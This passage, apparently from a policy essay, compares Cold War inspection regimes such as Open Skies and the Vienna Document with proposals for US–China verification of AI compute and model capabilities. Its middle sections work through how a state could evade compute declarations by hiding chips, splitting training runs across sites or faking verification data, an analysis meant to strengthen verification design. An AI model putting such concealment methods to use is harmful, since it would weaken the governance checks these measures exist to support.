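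The checks were also cheap. Britain spent about £12,000 on inspections of Warsaw Pact exercises in 1987 and £39,300 in 1988 (Hansard, 1989). They did not disrupt the armies that received them, either. Hansard (1997) lists seven evaluation visits and one inspection in Britain under the Vienna Document since 1992. In that inspection, Russian officers watched a commando brigade train in Scotland. The reference article *Vienna Document* gives an average of 90 inspections and 45 evaluation visits a year across all participating states between 1992 and 2012.

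So few visits could not have caught every violation. If a state could hide an exercise in any one of 20 areas and inspectors had no idea which, three visits to different areas during the exercise would have only a 15 per cent chance of finding it. In practice, satellites and other intelligence helped governments decide where to look. Lundin nevertheless considers Stockholm important mainly as a breakthrough in principle, which the armed forces of several countries had strongly resisted, rather than as protection against surprise attack. *Accord at Stockholm*, an article from the time, was more hopeful and argued that states could no longer mass their forces without quickly having to account for them.

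### How governments got round the rules

The thresholds suited the huge armies of the Cold War and became less useful as armies shrank. By 2010 most exercises in Europe were too small to require notice. The OSCE, which succeeded the CSCE, acknowledged that the deployments before the 2008 war between Russia and Georgia had been too small to require observers. Evaluation visits had fallen sharply because the quota was one visit a year for every 60 military units, and there were fewer units. States also tended to use up a country's three inspections early in the year, after which that country could hold exercises without having to accept another.

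A more serious gap in the rules was an exemption for snap exercises, which commanders spring on their own troops to test their readiness. The Stockholm negotiators did not require advance notice of these exercises because it would have spoiled the test. A government had to report a snap exercise only when it began, and had to invite observers only if it lasted more than 72 hours. On 26 February 2014, President Putin ordered a snap exercise of about 150,000 troops in western and central Russia. The next day, Russian soldiers without insignia seized the parliament building in Crimea.

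Governments also disagreed about what counted as one exercise. For Zapad in September 2017, Russia and Belarus declared about 12,700 troops, just under the 13,000 that would have obliged them to invite observers from every participating state. Germany's defence minister, Ursula von der Leyen, had predicted more than 100,000. Much of the difference came from drills elsewhere in Russia at about the same time, which Moscow treated as separate and Western governments counted as part of Zapad. Belarus invited some foreign observers, but a few officers at one training ground could not have settled the disagreement about the total.

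Western governments wanted to update the rules. The participating states had agreed in 2011 to reissue the Vienna Document at least every five years, according to a later OSCE account. But any change needed unanimous consent, and they had still not agreed on a new version when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. *The Future of the Vienna Document* (Shakirov, 2019) suggested smaller technical steps, such as using drones to observe exercises and setting rules for inspectors' satellite-navigation equipment. These steps would have modernised inspections without settling what Russia had to report.

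Russia refused a Latvian request for an inspection in January 2022. In February, with Russian forces massed near its borders, Ukraine used the Vienna procedure to ask Moscow what the forces were doing. Russia did not answer, and Ukraine called an emergency meeting for 15 February, nine days before Russia invaded.

No request for information could have stopped a government that had decided on war, and satellites had already photographed the build-up. Ukraine's request still had some value, because a state that has promised to answer within 48 hours has few innocent reasons for not answering.

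### Eisenhower's offer

At the Geneva summit in July 1955, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union give each other complete blueprints of their military establishments and open their skies to each other's photographic aircraft (*Statement on Disarmament Presented at the Geneva Conference*, Eisenhower, 1955). The plan, which became known as Open Skies, was far bolder than any of the rules on exercises. Eisenhower hoped it would ease fears of a surprise attack and prepare the way for disarmament under inspection.

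Khrushchev rejected Eisenhower's overflight proposal within hours. Charles Bohlen, the American ambassador in Moscow, recorded the exchange in *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva* (Bohlen, 1955). He described Khrushchev as polite but completely opposed. Khrushchev said that the flights would merely let each side's intelligence services confirm the fragments they already had, while leaving all the weapons in place. Eisenhower told Marshal Zhukov, the Soviet defence minister, that he would have paid a great many roubles for such photographs during the war. Zhukov and Khrushchev agreed that this was true in wartime. Eisenhower replied that the same knowledge would be reassuring in peacetime.

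Both sides had a point, since a photograph that shows no army preparing to attack may also show where to drop a bomb. The offer was also less balanced than it sounded, because the Soviet Union would have given up much more secrecy than the United States, where foreigners could already learn a good deal from newspapers and published maps. Meanwhile, the United States was secretly developing the U-2 spy plane, which began flying over Soviet territory without permission a year after the offer.

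Soviet leaders also feared that the flights would expose their weakness. Jones (2014), writing about his history of Open Skies, says that this fear largely explains their refusal, but that American officials saw the refusal as evidence of bad intentions. The officials then used the contrast between American openness and Soviet secrecy as propaganda. An offer of transparency can therefore deepen a secrecy spiral if the side making it treats a refusal as proof of hostility.

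### Reviving Open Skies

President George H. W. Bush revived the idea in 1989, this time for both alliances, to test whether Moscow was sincere about openness. Gorbachev supported the plan, but Jones describes strong resistance lower down in both governments. The Soviet armed forces obstructed real transparency, and American intelligence agencies wanted sensors far better than other countries could obtain. Two rounds of talks, in Ottawa and Budapest, failed.

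Bush made the American agencies drop their objections. The Soviet military held out until hardliners tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August 1991. When the coup failed, opponents of Open Skies lost their posts and the talks resumed. NATO and former Warsaw Pact states signed the treaty in Helsinki in March 1992, and it came into force on 1 January 2002.

### How a flight worked

The *Treaty on Open Skies* (Government of Canada, 2002) sets how many flights each member must accept each year (its passive quota) and how many it may make (its active quota). The United States had a passive quota of 42, as did Russia and Belarus together. Germany and Britain each had 12, and Portugal had two. No country could use more than half its active quota on one other member, so the United States could fly over Russia and Belarus at most 21 times a year.

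A flight proceeded in these steps:

1. The observing country gave at least 72 hours' notice of its arrival, without disclosing the route.
2. When its team arrived, the host inspected the aircraft and its sensors. The host could also insist on supplying the aircraft itself, in which case the visitors checked the sensors.
3. The visitors submitted a route, which could take in any point in the country. The host had four hours to accept it or propose changes for reasons such as flight safety, but the changes could not put any place out of sight.
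4. The flight could begin 24 hours after the visitors submitted the route, and had to finish within 96 hours of their scheduled arrival. Officials from the host country travelled on board.
5. Both sides watched as the film went into sealed containers. The host could have a copy, and any other member could buy one.

Seventy-two hours was too short for the host to move or hide a large force. The treaty also limited cameras to a ground resolution no better than 30 centimetres, so objects closer together than that would blur into one. Richter (2020), in *Attack on the Open Skies Treaty*, explains that such pictures were sharp enough to tell tanks from other armoured vehicles and to distinguish types of missile, but could not reveal radar signals or targeting software. Every sensor had to be commercially available to all members, so no country could bring secret equipment.

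### Why countries with satellites took part

By 2002 American satellites could take sharper pictures than the treaty allowed aircraft to take, and the United States didn't need permission to use them. But their orbits were predictable and hard to change, and clouds blocked their cameras. An aircraft could fly beneath the clouds on a route its crew had chosen a day earlier.

Open Skies photographs were also easier to use in public than satellite photographs. A government that releases a satellite photograph may reveal how good its satellites are, and a rival can call the photograph a fake. Open Skies flights carried people from both countries, and both countries could hold copies of the same film. BITS (2019) describes the authenticity of the images as largely undisputed, which gave the two sides a common basis for argument.

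Smaller allies gained the most, because they had few other ways to look for themselves. The Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* stresses that the flights let countries without satellites help gather evidence. Between March and July 2014, as Russia annexed Crimea and fighting spread in eastern Ukraine, Western countries made 22 flights over western Russia and Ukraine. They made a special flight in December 2018 after Russia seized Ukrainian naval vessels near the Kerch Strait. These flights gave the allies better information but did not stop the fighting.

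### Disputes and withdrawals

Treaty members made more than 1,500 flights between 2002 and 2019, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Open Skies Treaty at a Glance*. About 500 passed over Russia and Belarus, and American teams took part in about 200. Russia made only about 70 flights over the United States between 2002 and 2016 and used most of its quota in Europe.

One long dispute came from a clause that kept aircraft ten kilometres away from the border of any country outside the treaty. After its 2008 war with Georgia, Russia recognised the breakaway regions of Abkhazia and South Ossetia as independent states and applied the rule along its border with them. Accepting this would have implied that the regions were no longer part of Georgia, so in 2012 Georgia stopped letting Russia fly over its territory. By 2018 the dispute had prevented agreement on the annual quotas, and members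 made no regular flights that year. Russia's ban hardly limited observation, because the cameras could see into the strip from outside. The Arms Control Association reports that Russia's foreign ministry made the same point in defence of the ban.

Members also quarrelled over Kaliningrad, a heavily armed Russian region between Poland and Lithuania. In 2014 a Polish aircraft crossed back and forth over it for hours, forcing the authorities to close the airspace to other traffic. Russia responded by limiting flights over Kaliningrad to 500 kilometres. Richter considers the limit a breach of the rules, because no member could change them alone, but thinks observers could still see enough. The United States restricted Russian flights over Alaska and Hawaii in 2017. In 2019 Russia blocked part of an American and Canadian flight over a large military exercise in Siberia, citing safety.

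Some disputes did end in compromise. Russia lifted a minimum altitude for flights over Chechnya in 2016. In February 2020 it allowed an American, Estonian and Lithuanian team to fly 505 kilometres over Kaliningrad, as Davis notes in *The withdrawal of the United States from the Treaty on Open Skies*. By then the Trump administration had told its NATO allies that it meant to leave the treaty.

American officials justified leaving the Open Skies Treaty partly with an argument much like Khrushchev's. They accused Russia of using its flights to spy on the United States and, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Open Skies Another Dying Arms Control Agreement*, to identify targets. Richter rejects the espionage charge because American inspectors checked the Russian sensors and American officials were on board every flight. His reply deals with illegal spying better than with targeting,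 since a legal photograph of a power station could still help an attacker.

The United States gave notice in May 2020 that it would leave the Open Skies Treaty, and left that November. President Putin signed the law on Russia's withdrawal on 7 June 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* (2021), and Russia left in December. Davis reports that the remaining members had to address the risk that NATO countries would pass images from their flights to Washington. The United States could then still have seen images of Russian territory after Russia had lost the right to fly over the United States.

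### What a binding treaty added

Open Skies, the 1963 test ban, the 1987 missile treaty and the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea were legally binding, so they were not measures short of a treaty. The Helsinki, Stockholm and Vienna measures were political commitments, which governments promised to follow but parliaments did not have to ratify.

Political commitments were quicker to adopt and easier to change than treaties. The Stockholm rules took effect about three months after the negotiators finished, while it took almost ten years for enough countries to ratify Open Skies. The OSCE notes that governments revised the Vienna Document three times between 1990 and 1999, partly because revisions didn't need ratification. The Stockholm negotiators also created a right of inspection without a treaty, so even intrusive checks do not always require one.

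Giving up a treaty's legal force has disadvantages too. A member of Open Skies had to give six months' notice before leaving, and the others had to meet to discuss the consequences. A government can abandon a political commitment overnight without formally withdrawing, as Russia did in 2022 when it ignored Ukraine's question. Even so, the law gave limited protection. Congress had required 120 days' warning before the United States gave notice of withdrawal from Open Skies, but the administration gave notice without that warning.

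The difference could matter more for AI. A president can order an army to admit foreign inspectors, but would probably need a domestic law or the company's consent to let them into a commercial laboratory, and a promise between two presidents would provide neither.

### Did the measures reduce fear?

The timing of the European measures mostly supports the view that governments accepted them because they were already less afraid of one another, rather than becoming less afraid because of them. The Stockholm conference opened in January 1984, when relations were very poor, and made little progress for almost two years. It gained momentum after Reagan and Gorbachev met in Geneva in November 1985, but a substantial agreement became possible only in late summer 1986, when Moscow indicated that it would accept inspectors on its territory.

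Open Skies offers a stronger comparison, because two American presidents made much the same proposal 34 years apart. Khrushchev refused it at once. Gorbachev took it up, but his armed forces blocked it until the failed coup removed the plan's opponents. The Soviet leadership had changed far more in that time than the benefits of aerial photography. The later decline also fits this view, since the Vienna Document and Open Skies were both operating in 2014 and neither prevented relations from collapsing.

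There is also evidence that the measures had effects of their own. The Stockholm inspections began in 1987, when Soviet armies still occupied much of eastern Europe and nobody knew how long Gorbachev would stay in power. Western officers could see for themselves that exercises matched their announcements. In December 1987 the superpowers signed the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which provided for much more intrusive inspections. The Stockholm inspections may have helped make these acceptable. The OSCE doubts that Russia and the Western powers would have worked together to end the Yugoslav wars of the 1990s without the restraint that the Vienna Document and a treaty limiting conventional forces had established.

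This evidence is suggestive at best. The OSCE was defending its own document, and the great powers had other reasons to avoid a clash over Yugoslavia. British ministers reported that exercises followed the rules, but did not say that anyone felt safer. A record of officials who stopped fearing an attack after reading an inspector's report would be much better evidence.

Kydd's theory suggests a way to combine the two views. Admitting foreign officers would have hampered a surprise attack, so a leader planning one would have been less likely to agree to it. Gorbachev's decision to admit them was therefore evidence of his intentions, whatever the inspectors later found. On this account, the political change came first, and the measures helped convince outsiders that it was real.

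Governments should therefore adopt such measures while their leaders are on speaking terms, even if good relations make the measures seem unnecessary. If the US–China talks of autumn 2026 resemble those of 1986, Washington and Beijing have an opportunity to agree on procedures that they could not negotiate during a crisis.

### What carries over to AI

The duty to answer a question may be the easiest part of the European system to copy. Two governments could agree that either may ask about a suspicious AI project or a sudden purchase of computing power, and that the other must reply within a fixed time. They would not have to count anything or admit inspectors. A government could lie in its written reply, but it would risk exposure later, and failing to reply would give its rival reason for concern.

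American and Chinese experts could also draw on Open Skies to produce evidence that both sides will accept. They could agree on tests for dangerous abilities, check the testing software together and run it on the host's computers, much as Open Skies visitors could inspect the sensors on the host's aircraft. Each government would keep a copy of the results. The experts could also imitate the treaty's 30-centimetre limit on image resolution by reporting results in broad bands. A finding that a model is "below the danger level" for designing a biological weapon would offer some reassurance without revealing the model's exact score. It would not cover models that the host kept out of the test.

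The main difficulty in applying the European record to AI is that models are easy to hide. Tanks are large, can be in only one place at a time, and take weeks to assemble in large numbers. Anyone with the right hardware can copy a trained model in hours and run it in another building, and a photograph can't show what the model can do. The computers that train the largest models are easier to spot, so rules modeled on advance notice of military exercises would probably have to apply to training rather than to the finished model.

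Advance notice of a training run would also reassure a rival less than notice of a military exercise. After an exercise the troops go home and an observer can confirm that the danger has passed, whereas a completed training run leaves its owner with a new and possibly more dangerous system. A rival given 42 days' notice might learn only how long it has to catch up.

Even during the Cold War, counting troops missed some of the most alarming activities. In NATO's Able Archer exercise of November 1983, headquarters staff practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons. Few soldiers were in the field, so a threshold based on troop numbers was a poor guide to how threatening the exercise might look from Moscow. Historians still disagree about how seriously Soviet leaders feared that it was cover for an attack. A small team testing an AI system for cyberwarfare could cause similar alarm while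 using very little computing power.

China took no part in the European measures, but in 1996 it agreed with Russia and three Central Asian states to exchange information about forces near their shared borders and to give notice of exercises there. Those rules applied along a border that the countries wanted to settle. The United States and China would have no border to define the scope of their rules, so they would first have to decide which companies, data centres and projects to cover.

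They would also need thresholds that could keep up with the technology. The limits on exercises were out of date within about 15 years because smaller forces had become more capable. AI developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing power. If the computing power needed for a given ability halved every year, then after three years a training run just below a fixed threshold would produce what had once required eight times as much computing power. Changes to the Vienna Document needed unanimous consent, so any member could keep an outdated threshold in place by refusing to renegotiate it. The two governments could avoid this by agreeing at the start that the threshold would fall by a set amount each year.

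## Declaring compute and training runs

A regular declaration of computing power, or compute, would be the nearest AI equivalent to Europe's yearly calendar of military exercises. Each government would tell the other how many AI chips operate on its territory, where they are, and which large projects use them. Trained models are easy to hide, but the largest data centres draw as much electricity as a city, so a rival could compare the declared figures with power use.

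### What a declaration could contain

| Entry | What the government would state | What a rival could compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Region, owner, opening date, and the power available to the computers | Satellite images and building permits |
| Chips | The number of each type, with arrivals and departures since the last declaration | Sales records and factory output |
| Large training runs | Start date, expected length, number of chips and total computation | Almost nothing without access to the site |
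| Test results | Which dangerous abilities the developer tested for, and what it found | A repeat of the tests on the same model |

A government would declare how many chips it had at the start of the period, how many arrived, how many left or broke, and how many remained. A false figure would be hard to maintain for long, because each declaration would have to agree with the previous one and with foreign suppliers' records.

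A yearly declaration would go out of date quickly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, finds that the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, a yearly figure for the largest site would be too low by a factor of 3.3 by the time the next one arrived, compared with about 1.35 for a quarterly figure.

### Calculating training compute

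Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into building a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. An outsider can estimate it by multiplying four numbers:

training compute = chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and utilisation is the share of their top speed that they achieve in practice. Suppose a company runs 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, at 40 per cent utilisation for 90 days. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the total is 10⁵ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶, or about 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so this run would be about 15 times as large.

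A government that wanted to mislead its rival could leave out some of the chips or divide the run between several sites:

| Case | Per site | Total |
|---|---|---|
| All 100,000 chips at one site | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 3.1 × 10²⁶ |
| The state declares only 90,000 of them | 2.8 × 10²⁶ | 2.8 × 10²⁶ |
| The 10,000 undeclared chips working alone | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Four equal sites with no loss of efficiency | 7.8 × 10²⁵ | 3.1 × 10²⁶ |
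| Four equal sites, with utilisation down to 30 per cent | 5.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.3 × 10²⁶ |

Hiding a tenth of a country's chips would hardly change estimates of its overall compute, but in 90 days those chips could carry out a larger training run than GPT-4's, and in about 290 days they would reach 10²⁶ FLOP. Splitting the run between four sites would keep each site below 10²⁶ FLOP and still produce the same model. Declarations would therefore have to count all the computation used for each model, wherever it took place.

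Honest outsiders can also make large errors. The speed in the example is roughly that of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, in 16-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives almost twice that speed, 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, for the less precise 8-bit arithmetic that Epoch believes most leading developers now use for training. A rival who assumed the wrong precision would misjudge the run's compute by about a factor of two, a much bigger error than missing a tenth of the chips.

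### Who has to report at home

Some governments have required companies to report such figures. In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers to notify the federal government of training runs above 10²⁶ operations and required owners of very large computing clusters to report them. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk, and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish safety documents and report serious incidents to the state, but they don't have to announce a training run.

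Under these rules, a rival government such as China's learns only what Brussels, California or the companies make public. Domestic reporting would still be a useful basis for exchanging information between governments, because a government can't share figures it doesn't have. Without a federal reporting requirement like the one in the 2023 order, Washington would depend on what companies chose to tell it.

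Belfield, writing while the American order was in force, expected such duties to grow in stages. Companies would first give notice of large training runs, and later submit a risk assessment before starting one. Data centres would send auditors anonymised reports on how customers used their chips, and inspectors might eventually check those reports against the machines on site.

Researchers disagree about which way the threshold should move. Belfield describes one that rises over time, so that it catches only the few largest models. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that it will have to fall, because better methods will let smaller runs produce dangerous models. A rising threshold is useful for showing who is in the lead, and a falling one for showing who might have a dangerous model. Two governments could use both by describing their largest runs in detail and giving only a count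 of the smaller ones.

### What outsiders can already see

Researchers can estimate part of what a declaration would contain without secret intelligence. Epoch AI finds sites through company announcements, news reports and permits, then studies satellite images for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. It uses the number and size of the cooling fans to estimate how much heat a building can remove, and therefore roughly how much power its computers can use. At a Google site in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each implied a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Epoch then estimates the number of chips by dividing the computers' power by the amount each chip and its supporting equipment need.

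The method can produce large errors if an analyst misidentifies the equipment. Epoch first estimated a Microsoft site in Wisconsin at an implausible 1.5 gigawatts because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of chips.

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates the capacity of Colossus 2, in Tennessee, at about 946 megawatts and that of New Carlisle, which Amazon and Anthropic use, at 1,037. Epoch estimates that about 80 per cent of its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For Colossus 2 that means roughly 680 to 1,320 megawatts, so it is uncertain which site has more capacity.

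Power is also a poor guide to computing capacity when countries use different chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts a site in Inner Mongolia at 170 megawatts, with computing capacity equal to 81,000 H100 chips. The site has 18 per cent of Colossus 2's power but, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* (2026), only 7 per cent of its computing capacity, because Huawei's chips do less computation per watt. An American official who judged the site by its power alone would overestimate its computing capacity by a factor of about 2.5.

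*AI data centers updates* (Epoch AI, 2026) changed Epoch's earlier estimate of the Horinger site's capacity, which was equivalent to 89,000 H100s, by 9 per cent. Outside analysts are therefore unlikely to notice if a government leaves a tenth of its chips out of a declaration.

### Sites that nobody has declared

Epoch's database covers an estimated 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity (range 30 to 79 per cent), and most of the sites it lists are in the United States. Intelligence agencies presumably know of more sites, but a rival will worry most about those its own agencies have missed.

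According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), satellites can reliably find a 10-megawatt site, which has the capacity of about 10,000 H100s. Such a site fits into a fairly small building, where large cooling towers look out of place. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones. A site a tenth of the size uses the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel. A hundred H100s fit inside a 12-metre container with nothing unusual on the outside.

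The 10-megawatt limit comes from one study, in which a computer program recognised every data centre above that size and missed the four smaller ones in its sample. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the limit also applies only when nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a state could hide sites with the capacity of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. At the speed used in the earlier example, such sites could train models with roughly 3 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, enough to cross the European threshold and possibly the Californian one.

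Hiding chips can be expensive. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a state could run 100,000 H100-equivalents under water, but that the cost would make sense only if concealment were the main aim. Such a project would be easiest to detect before it opened, by watching the few companies that make suitable pressure vessels and the ships that lay power cables.

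Chip sales offer a separate check on national totals. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch data that trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect further work to leave about a million without a known owner. Even a complete list of owners would not show where the chips are. New production is easier to follow because few companies are involved. Only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits, and three companies make the high-speed memory.

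American export controls complicate this check. A Chinese company with smuggled chips would have good reason to leave them out of a declaration, since listing them would admit having them. The US government might have to promise not to use the declared figures to enforce its controls, and Congress would probably resist that.

A rival's incomplete intelligence can still make a declaration more honest, because the declaring state doesn't know which sites the rival has found. Suppose the rival has found half of the state's large sites. If the state leaves three out of its declaration at random, there is a one-in-eight chance that the rival knows about none of them. A careful state would improve those odds by leaving out its best-hidden sites.

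### Inspections and hardware-based proofs

Satellites and sales records can't show what a chip is computing. A rival needs access to the site, its staff or the hardware to find that out. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats satellite images as a supplement to six stronger kinds of check. Three rely on people (whistleblowers, interviews and spying) and three on equipment.

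| Check | What it could confirm | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and sales records | The size of large sites, and rough national totals | Analysts already use them | Hidden sites and smuggled chips |
| Visits by inspectors | The number of chips at a declared site | Could begin at once if the host agreed | Undeclared sites |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Almost any claim | Need little preparation | Fear, loyalty and skilful lying |
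| Power sensors and repeated calculations | Whether a declared training run matches the work the chips did | Need research and computers that both sides trust | Faked data that passes the test |
| Devices that record traffic between chips | Whether the chips did undeclared work | Need research, and new hardware in the strongest versions | Tampering |
| Security features inside chips | Which programs the chips ran | Vulnerable until research advances | Back doors from the manufacturer |

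Inspectors could begin by counting the chips at a declared site and installing cameras to check that none leave. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) judged that governments could do this immediately, while most other methods needed years of research. They preferred tracking chips to hunting for secret data centres, because developers are learning to train one model across many small sites.

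Checking a training run is harder. The developer could save the state of the model at regular intervals. Inspectors could then choose an interval, rerun it on a computer that both sides trust, and check whether the result matches. They would do this for enough of the declared work to show that too little computing time remained for a secret project, a method researchers call compute accounting.

Even a small gap in the accounts can be dangerous. In the earlier example, 100,000 chips working for 90 days would provide 9 million chip-days. If inspectors confirmed the use of 95 per cent of them, the remaining 450,000 chip-days could supply about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough to cross the European threshold.

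Hardware could do some of the checking without inspectors on site. One proposal is to attach a sealed processor to each AI chip to record the chip's activity and report only whether it has followed the rules. Aarne and Petrie (*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, 2025) think existing commercial designs are probably too weak, because manufacturers built them to resist less determined attackers and rushed them to market. A foreign government would also suspect a hidden back door. Aarne and Petrie suggest fitting two processors, one from each side, and locking the chip if their outputs disagree.

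Factories would need checking as well. Aarne and Petrie propose testing a random one in every thousand finished devices. If someone slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, this would give a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version of the sealed processor in less than two years and add it to existing chips. Baker and colleagues are more cautious and expect all the equipment-based checks to remain beatable until there is substantial research progress.

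Koopmanschap and Barten worry less about known sites, because inspectors who could not verify a machine could insist on switching it off. This solution fits a treaty that gives inspectors that power, but under a voluntary declaration they could only report that they were unsure, and the rival would have to decide how to interpret that.

### What compute figures miss

Barnett cites estimates that the training compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a model takes 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, an equally capable one would take 10²⁶ a year from now at the slowest rate. At the fastest, it would take 5 × 10²⁴, which is below every threshold in force. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that sent American technology shares down in January 2025, took only about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so a declaration based on the European threshold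 would have left it out.

Reinforcement learning causes a different problem, because much of its computation can go into letting the model attempt practice tasks. From outside, this looks like customers using a finished model, and it does not all have to take place at one site. SB 53 counts reinforcement learning towards its threshold, and a declaration could do the same, but a rival would struggle to check the figure. The figure also would not show how good the tasks were, and better tasks can produce a better model from the same amount of computation.

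The largest omission from these declarations may be the computing power that companies use to run AI agents. Barnett points out that a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. If each copy needed eight chips, a data centre with 100,000 could run 12,500 copies at once. Those copies might work on AI research and discover better training methods without any training run large enough to declare. Governments could reduce this gap by declaring how their leading developers divide computing power between training, internal research and customers. Anthropic has already published its own breakdown, so the request is not far-fetched. However, separating research from ordinary use would require far more access than counting chips.

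### The biological weapons reports

Governments have tried voluntary yearly reporting before. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans an entire class of weapons but has no inspectors. In 1986 its members agreed to exchange information every year to reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions", and in 1991 they expanded the forms. The reports now cover laboratories, biological defence programmes, unusual outbreaks of disease, past weapons programmes and vaccine factories. Members treat this reporting as a political commitment, so it is a close parallel to declaring computing power.

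Shearer, Potter and colleagues found in *BWC confidence-building measures* that fewer than half of the members reported in any given year before 2021, a span of more than three decades. Participation has since risen to about 60 per cent of the members, with 106 reports in 2023 and 113 in 2024, according to CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025).

Practical help probably contributed to the rise. According to *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (United Nations, 2025), a transcript of talks in Geneva, the convention's small support unit had trained 1,888 people since 2022. The number of members that had never reported fell from 62 in 2020 to 35 in August 2025. Some national officials still lacked the authority to demand the information from other ministries or laboratories. An American official compiling figures from private AI companies could face the same problem.

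Few officials study the reports they receive. Daniel Feakes, the head of the support unit, described a poll of about 60 people at a workshop for national officials. Only 7 per cent regularly read other countries' reports, and 29 per cent never did. Outside experts can't easily do the reading for them, because governments closed 65 per cent of the 2025 reports to the public. Shearer and colleagues add that the convention has no staff assigned to analyse the reports.

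Nobody checks the reports either. Feakes told the meeting that they are "neither declarations nor a substitute for verification". The Soviet Union took part in the early exchanges while running a vast secret biological weapons programme, which President Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. Negotiations on a binding system of checks stopped in 2001, and the convention still had no formal verification in August 2026, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Shearer and colleagues conclude that the reports have not meaningfully increased confidence that members obey the ban.

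Some of these failures would matter less in an exchange between Washington and Beijing. With only two participants, a missing report would be obvious, and both intelligence services would read the reports closely. A large data centre is also much easier to recognise from above than a laboratory growing dangerous germs. But the Soviet case is a serious warning, since a state with something to hide can use regular reports as cover. The age of the forms is also a warning. Members last changed them substantially in 1991, but an AI form written as recently as 2024 would already miss much of the computing power that agents use.

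The reports do have one benefit that doesn't depend on whether other countries believe them. CBW Events notes that preparing them makes ministries talk to one another and shows a government what is happening in its own laboratories. Similarly, an administration that had to declare its country's largest training runs would first have to find out about them.

### Sharing sites and capabilities

In August 2026 Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed that the United States and China tell each other where their major AI data centres are and share updates on what their unreleased models can do. He hopes this would help them prepare for later verification and judge whether the other is close to building a dangerous system. He makes the proposal in one short paragraph of a longer argument for keeping the option of restraining AI, and does not say how often the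 governments would report or how they would check each other.

The list of locations could help an attacker choose targets. The added danger is small for large American sites, because Epoch already publishes their locations and estimates their power. It would be greater for sites the rival had not found. Barnett himself writes that governments might, in extreme cases, have to use military force to stop a country that broke a future agreement. A Chinese official who read that passage could reasonably see the proposed list as a list of targets.

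Naming only the region of each site would reduce this danger but make the list harder to check. Barnett expects governments to resist including military data centres, but a declaration without them would omit the machines a rival feared most.

Capability updates would be more useful to spies because they would show which company had the best unreleased model and was therefore most worth stealing from. They would also reveal the exact gap between the two countries, which can speed up a close race. Khrushchev rejected Open Skies for a similar reason, believing it would help US intelligence services.

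The burden would also fall unevenly. Permits and company announcements already reveal most of the largest American sites, so China would give up more by listing its own. American companies have the strongest models, so the United States would give up more through capability updates. This imbalance might make a bargain possible, in which each side accepts the half it likes less to get the other half.

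Barnett doubts that leaders would accept intrusive verification today, but notes that the United States and the Soviet Union admitted each other's inspectors to nuclear sites despite deep mistrust. A first exchange of AI data could avoid inspectors. Every three months, each government could list its civilian data centres above 100 megawatts by region, with their power in broad bands, and answer questions about any that seemed to be missing. Each side could compare the list with its own satellite images to check how honestly the other reported what it could already see. Capability updates could start with a single statement of whether any model had crossed an agreed danger level.

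Such an exchange would reveal few secrets, but it could create false confidence, because a state could report truthfully on every visible site and conceal the one that mattered. The right to ask questions would therefore have to extend to smaller and military sites that neither government had listed.

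## Publishing safety frameworks and risk reports

Leading AI companies already publish documents on what their models can do and how they would respond if one turned out to be dangerous. A rival country can't learn either from a declaration of computing power. The companies write these documents mainly for customers, regulators and critics at home, but foreign officials can read them too.

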